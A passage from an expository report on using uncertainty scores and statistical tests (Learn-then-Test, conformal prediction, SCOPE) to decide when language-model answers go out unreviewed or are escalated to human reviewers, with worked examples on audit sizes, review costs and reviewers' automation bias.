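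Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as a hypothesis test. The hypothesis to disprove is that the threshold's true error rate is above the target α. If the threshold accepts *n* labelled answers and *E* of them are wrong, the p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors when the true rate is exactly α:

$$p=\sum_{k=0}^{E}\binom{n}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{n-k}.$$

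The threshold passes if *p* is at most δ, the risk of a false pass the organisation will accept. For 90% confidence, δ is 0.10.

The test needs the fewest accepted answers when none are wrong, and the formula then reduces to $(1-\alpha)^n$. With a 5% target, $0.95^{45}$ is just under 0.10 and $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05, so a single threshold chosen in advance needs 45 accepted answers without an error for 90% confidence, or 59 for 95%. Each error found raises the number needed.

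| Errors found | Accepted answers needed, 90% confidence | Accepted answers needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 | 77 | 93 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 |

These are counts of accepted answers, so a threshold that accepts half of all cases needs twice as many labels. With samples this small, the test also rejects many good thresholds. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance of 45 right answers in a row is only 40%. With 500 accepted answers, the test allows 18 errors, and the same threshold would pass about 99% of the time.

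### Trying several thresholds

An organisation that tests ten thresholds has ten chances of a false pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each of the ten needs a p-value of 0.01 or less. Here are four of the ten thresholds for the staff assistant.

| Answers accepted | Errors | Error rate in the sample | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 0.0005 |
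| 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 0.0016 |
| 700 | 25 | 3.6% | 0.045 |
| 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 0.54 |

With the correction, the assistant can accept 600 of the 1,000 answers.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The organisation orders the thresholds in advance, normally from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 0.10 and stops at the first failure. It can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 10%. If all the stricter thresholds pass, this method accepts 700 answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that it gave much better results than Bonferroni in their experiments.

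However, one unlucky early result can end the sequence. If the strictest threshold accepts 100 answers and two are wrong, the p-value is 0.118 and testing stops. The first threshold should therefore accept a fair number of cases. Another option is to start the sequence at several points and divide δ among them.

*Learn then Test* requires the organisation to fix the candidate thresholds before it looks at the labels. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) also describes a version that chooses one threshold using some of the labels and tests it on the rest, with no correction. The organisation can then search freely for a threshold, but it has fewer labels for the test. With half the sample, the third threshold in the table might accept 350 answers with 12 errors, and it would narrowly fail with a p-value of 0.106.

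A stricter threshold can cost less than the loosest one that passes. Accepting 700 answers instead of 600 saves $500 in reviews but adds 10 errors, which cost $1,000.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies fixed-sequence testing to language models that judge other models' writing. The judge picks the better of two summaries or two chatbot replies, and its choice counts as right if it matches the human preference. Mistral-7B judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, GPT-3.5 takes over, and if GPT-3.5's confidence is below its own threshold, GPT-4 takes over. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict.

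Each model judges the pair five times, with a different set of example choices in each prompt to imitate five human annotators. Its confidence is the average probability it gives the preferred option. Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on 500 labelled comparisons with δ at 0.10, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits of the data.

| Method | Summaries: answer rate | Summaries: runs meeting the 10% target | Chatbot replies: answer rate | Chatbot replies: runs meeting the 15% target |
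|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, taking its confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, loosest threshold that met the target in the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models with fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Thresholds chosen only because they met the target in the sample failed about half the time, as in the 800-answer example. With the test, the system met the target in about 91% of runs, close to the guaranteed 90%. The answer rates were similar, but the last row also uses more models, so the table doesn't show how much the test alone lowers the answer rate.

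Using one imitated annotator instead of five lowered the answer rate on the chatbot replies only from 63.2% to 60.9%. It also cut the cost from 2.8 times to about two thirds of the cost of having GPT-4 judge every pair once.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one a stated share of the time. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) analyses a version that works with any model. Suppose the assistant chooses from a fixed list of answers, and the organisation has 99 labelled questions. An answer's score is one minus the probability the model gave it. The organisation records the score of the right answer to each question and takes the 95th smallest as a cut-off. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new question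 comes from the same source, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time.

An escalation rule could send out an answer whenever the prediction set contains only one, but the 95% coverage guarantee doesn't apply to those answers on their own. If 40% of questions get a single-answer set and all the misses, 5% of questions, fall among them, 12.5% of the answers sent out will be wrong.

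Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, a successor to *Trust or Escalate*, aim directly at the accepted error rate. Their rule keeps a running total over the accepted cases in the sample. A right answer lowers the total by α and a wrong one raises it by 1 − α. The rule picks the loosest threshold for which

$$\sum_{\text{accepted}}(e_i-\alpha)\le -1,$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With a 5% target, 20 right answers and no errors are enough, compared with the 45 that Learn-then-Test needs. A threshold that accepts 800 answers with 39 errors also passes, although its p-value is about 0.48.

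The rule needs less evidence because its guarantee is weaker. It is designed to keep the error rate below the target on average over all the samples that the organisation might have drawn. The organisation draws only one sample, and the threshold set from it may still let the error rate exceed the target.

Badshah and colleagues tested the rule on judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 1,000 random splits of 2,000 comparisons. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so a large share of the splits probably exceeded 10%. The answer rate ranged from 25% for the smallest judge on the hardest of three benchmarks to 98% for a 32-billion-parameter judge on the easiest. On the hardest benchmark, lowering the target to 5% reduced the 70-billion-parameter judge's answer rate from 54% to 7%.

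*SCOPE* reports accepting up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a simple threshold. That gain comes from its uncertainty score, which averages the judge's probabilities for each pair across both orders, while the simple threshold used the probability from one order. With the same score, a rule without the extra margin of 1 would have accepted at least as many verdicts as *SCOPE* did.

The average guarantee can also fail. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case where this happens with the published method from which *SCOPE* takes its rule. When the answers are sorted by rising uncertainty, the first 10% are all correct, the next 10% all wrong, the next 40% all correct and the last 40% all wrong. With 25 labelled cases and a 20% target, the exact average error rate is 20.8%.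 The original proof is flawed because it treated the labelled cases and the new case as interchangeable, although the rule used only the labelled cases to choose the threshold.

The practical effect seems small, since the rule's error rate never exceeded 20.3% across twelve combinations of model and question set. Wang, Ye and colleagues also proposed a repaired method, which starts from a threshold certified on separate labels and loosens it by a limited amount. Learn-then-Test accepted more answers than the repaired method in 51 of 60 comparisons. It also gives a guarantee for the threshold the organisation will actually use, so it looks like the better choice for the staff assistant.

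### The price of a weak score

The binomial test's guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the uncertainty score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that this kind of control holds regardless of how well the model fits the data. If the assistant's score were random, about 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong at every threshold. With a 5% target, usually no threshold would pass the test, so every question would go to an expert and the assistant would be useless even though the guarantee held.

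A better score lets the assistant answer more questions under the same guarantee. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found this after training models to state their confidence more accurately and using Learn-then-Test to set thresholds. More labels also help. The medical system in *Unanimously Wrong* sets separate thresholds for unanimous and disputed answers. Increasing the number of labelled questions from about 370 to 875 raised the share of unanimous answers accepted from 55% to 89%, with a 15% target.

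The answer rate also depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. In tests by Wang, Ye and colleagues, one 7-billion-parameter model had nearly the same AUROC on common-sense questions (0.827) as on trivia (0.823). With a 20% target, *SCOPE*'s rule accepted 99.8% of the model's common-sense answers but only 34.7% of its trivia answers, because the model made far more mistakes on trivia.

### What rescaling can and cannot fix

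Labelled cases can also turn a badly calibrated score into an accurate probability. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Platt scaling fits two constants, *a* and *b*. If the original score *s* is itself a probability, a common form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a\log\frac{s}{1-s}+b.$$

Suppose the assistant gives 200 answers a 60% chance of being wrong and the other 800 a 20% chance, when the true rates are 30% and 5%. Setting *a* to 1.17 and *b* to −1.32 corrects both figures. The 200 answers still rank above the 800, so the AUROC stays at 0.72. (Temperature scaling can reorder a few cases when there are more than two options, but it isn't designed to improve the ranking.) Fitting separate constants for leave and IT questions can improve the ranking across the two topics, but not within either one.

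An organisation that tests its thresholds on labelled cases doesn't need to rescale the scores first, because the same answers would pass with or without rescaling. Rescaling helps when errors have different costs. If a wrong answer costs $100 on one topic and $1,000 on another, accurate probabilities let the software apply the same cost rule to both.

Rescaling a score with an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't make it useful for escalation. In the *SCOPE* experiments, the 70-billion-parameter judge's stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the four scores on all three benchmarks, between 0.06 and 0.10. But its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.49, so it didn't help in choosing which verdicts to escalate.

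Some scores don't rise or fall steadily with the error. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked gpt-5.6-terra to predict from a written description how often a weighted three-sided die would land on each side, and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The error in this table is the distance between the predicted and true probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2.

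| What the description revealed | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| That the die was weighted | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| The direction of the bias | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Almost everything | 0.007 | 14.8 |

A Platt curve either rises throughout or falls throughout, so it can't match this pattern. Escalating the predictions with the lowest confidence did no better than choosing at random.

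### Why the bound doesn't cover each case

The tested error rate is an average over all accepted answers, so the rate for some groups can be much higher. Vovk gives the example of a method with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Suppose 90% of the staff assistant's accepted answers are about leave, and 1.7% of those are wrong, while the other 10% are about IT, and 12.5% of those are wrong. About 2.8% of all accepted answers are then wrong, so the threshold meets a 5% target even though one in eight accepted IT answers is wrong.

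A guarantee for every single question would solve this, but no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. Lei and Wasserman proved this for numerical predictions in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), and Vovk extended the proof to predictions from a list of options. If a method has 95% coverage for each individual question, whatever the data look like, then for almost any question that isn't an exact repeat, its set of predicted answers must include each possible answer at least 95% of the time. With 20 possible answers, the set would contain at least 19 on average, too many to be useful.

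This is because a finite sample may contain no information about the new question. If 1 in 10,000 questions is of a certain type, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing that type. The threshold would then be the same whether the assistant always got that type right or always got it wrong. Vovk's result does not apply to questions that recur exactly, since the organisation can label enough copies of those.

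*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a weaker guarantee that covers every group above a certain size. It proves that no method does essentially better than the crude one of tightening the overall target until no such group can exceed its limit. To keep errors below 5% in every possible tenth of the accepted answers, the overall error rate would have to be below 0.5%. Showing that takes 460 accepted answers without an error, compared with 45 for an overall rate below 5%.

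*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) notes, in its review of ways around the impossibility results, that guarantees are possible for groups named in advance. The organisation can therefore test topics such as leave and IT separately, each with its own labels and threshold. With ten topics, each needs at least 45 accepted answers. For all ten guarantees to hold together with 90% confidence, each topic needs 90 accepted answers without an error, or 900 in total.

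### When the questions, documents or model change

The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the sample. If IT grows from 10% to 50% of the accepted answers, the accepted error rate in the example above rises from 2.8% to 7.1%, even though the error rate within each topic stays the same.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* states that its guarantee covers the complete frozen system, including every step that produces and checks an answer. For the staff assistant, that system includes the model version, prompt, search engine, document collection and threshold. Even a more accurate model may need a new test, because its scores may mean something different.

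A threshold can still work after some changes. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on replies from one group of chatbots and tested them on replies from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with a slightly lower answer rate. But the organisation has to label new cases to find out whether a change was harmless.

### Auditing the accepted answers

Once escalation is running, experts label the escalated answers as part of their work, but they also have to audit a random sample of the accepted answers to find confident errors.

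Suppose the assistant gets 4,000 questions in a month and accepts 2,800 answers. The experts audit a random 5% of these (140 answers) and find 4 errors. The estimated error rate among accepted answers is 2.9%, which means about 80 confident errors, or 2% of all answers. If the experts also correct 240 wrong answers among the 1,200 escalated answers, the assistant made about 320 errors and escalation caught 75% of them.

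The estimate is rough. The binomial formula also gives an upper limit, which is the highest error rate that would still leave a 10% chance of finding 4 or fewer errors. Here the limit is 5.6%, so the audit doesn't confirm that the assistant still meets its 5% target. Finding only 3 errors would have confirmed this. The organisation could combine this audit with the next month's, as long as nothing important has changed, or check a larger share.

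Audits also provide labels for setting a new threshold. If the new threshold is stricter, the organisation can use the audited answers that would still pass, since they are a random sample of all the answers that would pass. If it is looser, the organisation also needs escalated answers. Experts have labelled all of the escalated answers but only 5% of the accepted ones, so each audited answer must count 20 times as much as an escalated one. The simple binomial test doesn't apply to weighted labels, so a fresh random sample is safer.

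The same caution applies to labels collected to improve the system. In a second test, Lail had a model predict how 100 annotators would label pairs of sentences, then added labels for a tenth of the pairs. Choosing the pairs with the highest estimated uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge removed 83% more error than choosing those with the highest total uncertainty, though choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well. Selecting cases in these ways can make labelling more efficient, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often accepted answers are wrong.

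A small audit can easily miss a change that affects only a few questions. Suppose the carry-over limit changes and 28 of the month's 2,800 accepted answers repeat the old limit. A 5% audit has a 24% chance of including none of them. If it includes one or two, the overall error rate will hardly change, so an expert has to read the errors and recognise that the handbook is out of date.

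## How much human review do these signals save?

A threshold set on labelled cases limits the error rate, but the number of reviews can vary. Many organisations instead have a fixed number of reviewers and want to know how many errors those reviewers can remove.

### A fixed number of reviews

Suppose a moderation team receives 10,000 cases a day, the model gets 400 of them wrong, and the reviewers have time for 500. The 500 cases with the highest uncertainty scores include 150 of the errors. If the reviewers fix 80% of the errors they see, 280 remain and the error rate falls from 4% to 2.8%.

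| | Errors among the 500 | Errors fixed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random cases | 20 | 16 | 384 (3.8%) |
| 500 riskiest cases | 150 | 120 | 280 (2.8%) |
| Same score, but reviewers fix every error | 150 | 150 | 250 (2.5%) |
| Better score, but reviewers still fix 80% | 200 | 160 | 240 (2.4%) |

Most of the 280 errors never reach a reviewer, so even perfect reviewers would remove only 30 more. If reviewers wrongly change 2% of the 350 correct answers they read, they also add 7 errors.

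The team can use the cost rule to check whether 500 reviews are enough. If the next 500 cases contain 50 errors, reviewers would fix 40 of them. At $5 per review and $100 per error, those reviews would cost $2,500 and save $4,000, so it would be worth hiring more reviewers. The team also needs a plan for busy days, because a threshold that flags 500 cases on average might flag 700 on a Monday. If decisions can wait until evening, the team can rank the whole day's cases and review the top 500. A staff assistant has to answer within seconds, so it needs spare reviewers or a stricter limit on what it escalates.

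### Content moderation

Bachar and colleagues tested how many reviews a trained score saves in content moderation. Seven of the nine authors work for Zefr, a moderation company, so they know the work well but have a commercial interest in the result.

The score comes from the small regression model mentioned earlier, which predicts whether the moderation model is right. Its inputs are the stated confidence, the "inconclusive" codes and, for the five likeliest tokens, the highest probability, the gap between the top two and the entropy.

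The main test used short texts that people had labelled for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. The second model learned from about 3,500 cases and was tested on about 900, of which 150 had been classified wrongly. Bachar and colleagues compared the second model with escalation based on a single measure, such as the gap between the top two probabilities. They report the number of escalations but not how many errors each method caught. Their F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, imply the counts below.

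| Moderation model | Best single measure: reviewed | Errors caught | Trained second model: reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 331 | 117 | 148 | 105 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 248 | 120 | 162 | 108 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 315 | 117 | 227 | 111 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 258 | 126 | 212 | 123 |

With gpt-4o-mini, the trained model more than halved the reviews and missed 12 more errors. That is a large saving in reviewers' time, but the paper's dollar figures overstate its value. They come from this formula, where $c_{\text{err}}$ is the cost of an error and $c_{\text{rev}}$ the cost of a review:

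$$C=c_{\text{err}}\times\text{missed}+c_{\text{rev}}\times\text{reviewed}-c_{\text{err}}\times\text{caught}.$$

The formula's first term already leaves out the errors that reviewers caught, and its last term subtracts them again. Under this formula, the cost for gpt-4o-mini fell from $132 with the best single measure to $38. With no review, it was $127.

Without the last term, the results are much less favourable. A review costs 0.64 times as much as an error here. For gpt-4o-mini, the total cost equals that of 150 errors with no review, 245 with the single measure and 140 with the trained model. The trained model therefore saves about 7% compared with accepting every answer. Reviews reduce the total cost only if more than 64% of the escalated answers are wrong. The share was 71% for gpt-4o-mini but 58% for gpt-4.1-mini, where accepting every answer would have been cheaper.

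An organisation with cheaper reviews would benefit more, because it would escalate more cases under either method. The trained model ranks cases better (an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for gpt-4o-mini), so it should then save many reviews at the same error rate. The exact numbers will differ in live use, because Bachar and colleagues fixed the number of errors in each test set.

On a harder set of about 300 short videos, 45 of them misjudged, escalations fell from 107 to 80 for gpt-4o-mini and from 90 to 20 for gemini-2.5-flash-lite. But the F1 scores imply that the number of errors caught with gemini-2.5-flash-lite also fell, from about 30 to about 8, so its drop in escalations shouldn't be counted as a saving.

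### Actions and answers that skip review

Hayes and colleagues ran two similar simulations with *Pinocchio*'s trained scorer, using 1,953 benchmark answers from three models. In one, an AI agent acts without review only when the scorer's estimated probability of a right answer is high enough. In the other, a helpdesk reviews the answers with the lowest probabilities first.

| | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-397B |
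|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed share, if 90% of those must be right | 29% | 35% | 27% |
| Unreviewed share, if 95% of those must be right | 14% | 17% | 21% |
| Reported review needed for "95% system accuracy" | 78% | 79% | 79% |

The paper compares the 79% with the 100% needed when reviewing in random order. That comparison makes sense only if 95% of the *unreviewed* answers must be right. In random order, the unreviewed answers are never much more accurate than the overall average of 52%, so the helpdesk would have to read everything.

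If the target is instead that 95% of all answers are right after review, the helpdesk needs far fewer reviews. The scorer's top group contained 34% to 43% of each model's answers, and 88% to 90% of those were right. Sending this group out unread would leave errors in 3.5% to 4.9% of all answers. If reviewers corrected every error in the remaining answers, they would need to read only 57% to 66% of all answers, compared with about 90% if they read them in random order.

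These shares are high because nearly half the answers were wrong. Hayes and colleagues chose benchmarks that strong models find difficult. A staff assistant that is wrong 10% of the time would need much less review. The simulations involved no real actions and no human reviewers.

Hayes and colleagues also modelled a telehealth service, assuming $25 for a physician's review, $10 for a nurse's and 50 cents for an automated answer. The cost of 1,006 queries fell from $25,150, with physicians reviewing everything, to $11,654, but 26 wrong answers went out unreviewed. The calculation doesn't include the cost of those errors. The saving is $519 per unreviewed wrong answer, so if a wrong medical answer costs more than that on average, having physicians check everything would be cheaper.

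### Screening papers for medical reviews

Researchers writing a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, first read thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which papers to keep. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha, 2026) tested whether an outside uncertainty signal helps a language model do this. It used eight reviews of drug classes, with 310 to 2,544 papers each. A small separate classifier labelled each paper "include" or "exclude", or "maybe" if the probabilities it gave those two labels were within 0.15 of each other. GPT-5.4-mini then decided whether to keep the paper, with or without the classifier's output in its prompt.

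The main measure was work saved at 95% recall, which is the share of papers a reviewer could skip while still finding 95% of the relevant ones, minus the 5% that random skipping would allow. Giving GPT-5.4-mini the classifier's scores for every paper raised work saved from 0.47 to 0.52, so with 10,000 papers, a reviewer could skip about 5,700 instead of 5,200. F1 rose by 0.011, and the share of relevant papers the model kept didn't change significantly.

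Most of the saving came from the language model alone, and the extra 5 points are uncertain. The result for work saved (p = 0.039) was one of many comparisons. It is also based on the reviewer stopping as soon as they have found 95% of the relevant papers, but in a real review, they wouldn't know when they had reached 95% without checking a sample of the skipped papers.

Giving the model scores only for the "maybe" papers brought no significant improvement on any measure, though Rahgozar and Mortezaagha recommend it because it adds little computation. The classifier marked 14.5% of papers as "maybe", and these included only 21% of the relevant ones, so selecting papers by that label was not much better than picking them at random.

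They also asked the model to reconsider when its first reply sounded unsure or reported less than high confidence. This happened on 22% of papers, and the model reportedly never changed its decision. A software fault may explain that result, because the second requests should have increased the text processed by more than a fifth, but the total was the same as for single requests. The study didn't test human reviewers either.

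### What a wrong answer does to the reviewer

All these estimates are based on perfect reviewers, and the capacity example is based on reviewers who fix 80% of errors. The real figure may be much lower when reviewers see the model's answer along with the case.

In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. About 70% of each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group given errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other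 group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The loss is an average over all six cases. If the three sound suggestions worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the other three cases was about 28 points. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done without advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI assistant's answer with its sources and let them revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the result is less reassuring when the published counts are split by whether the assistant was right.

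| | Decisions | Physicians right alone | Physicians right after seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Assistant wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

If reviewers fixed only 34% of the errors they saw, the moderation team with 500 reviews a day would fix 51 errors instead of 120, and 3.5% of its cases would still be wrong.

In this study, seeing the assistant's answer helped by 16 points when it was right and hurt by 18 when it was wrong, so showing it helps on balance when fewer than about 47% of the answers are wrong. In the capacity example, 30% of the escalated answers are wrong, so reviewers would do slightly better if they saw the model's answer. Among the answers that Bachar and colleagues' system escalated for gpt-4o-mini, 71% were wrong, so reviewers would probably do better without seeing them. The better a score is at picking out errors, the stronger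 the case for hiding the model's answer. The break-even point will vary with the task, and only 92 decisions in the study involved a wrong answer.

Wrong answers were more persuasive when a cited source seemed to support them. Physicians who were initially right kept their answer after the assistant gave a wrong one in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The physicians judged the support themselves, and harder questions may explain part of the difference.

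Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

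Asking reviewers to decide before they see the model's answer isn't enough, because the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did that and still gave up correct answers after seeing the model's. It is safer to record the reviewer's own decision and send any disagreement with the model to a second person. This adds little work for yes-or-no moderation, but for the staff assistant, the expert would have to look up the rule without seeing the draft, which takes longer than approving the draft.

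Showing reviewers an uncertainty score may also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a rating averaged over three different models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true effect could be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't show which cues helped. If all three rating models made the same mistake, a wrong answer would get a green light, which could make reviewers less careful.

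### Escalating by stakes

An organisation can also escalate cases based on the consequences of a wrong answer. It lists the actions that a person must always review, such as payments above a set amount, deleting records or ending someone's contract. This rule doesn't depend on an uncertainty score, so these actions reach a reviewer even when the model is confident and wrong.

Hayes and colleagues suggest using confidence to decide whether an agent may send emails, make trades or change databases without review, and they describe these actions as irreversible. But in their own results, even at the stricter setting, up to 5% of the unreviewed actions would be wrong. If a bad trade loses $1,000, the average loss is up to $50 per unreviewed trade, or up to ten times the price of a $5 review.

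For expensive mistakes, local data can't realistically justify skipping review. If an error costs $10,000 and a review costs $5, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.05%. To show with 90% confidence that the average error rate is below 0.05%, the organisation would need about 4,600 accepted answers with no errors.

Stakes can also change which cases should get the limited review slots. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 daily cases are payments, 8 of them are wrong, and a wrong payment costs $5,000. The table compares giving all 500 slots to the riskiest cases with reserving 200 for the payments. It again assumes that reviewers fix 80% of the errors they see.

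| | Payment errors seen | Other errors seen | Errors fixed | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 riskiest cases | 3 | 147 | 120 | $23,760 |
| All 200 payments and the 300 riskiest other cases | 8 | 110 | 94 | $40,800 |

Reserving the slots fixes fewer errors but prevents much more loss. Similarly, Bachar and colleagues list their single fixed cost per error as a limitation because the cost of a mistake varies with its severity.

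A list of high-stakes actions will also miss some. An answer about notice periods looks harmless, but an employee might resign because of it. Reviewers may stop looking closely when 192 of the 200 payments they see each day are correct. They could then approve most of the 8 incorrect ones, so they should work out each amount from the invoice before seeing the model's figure.
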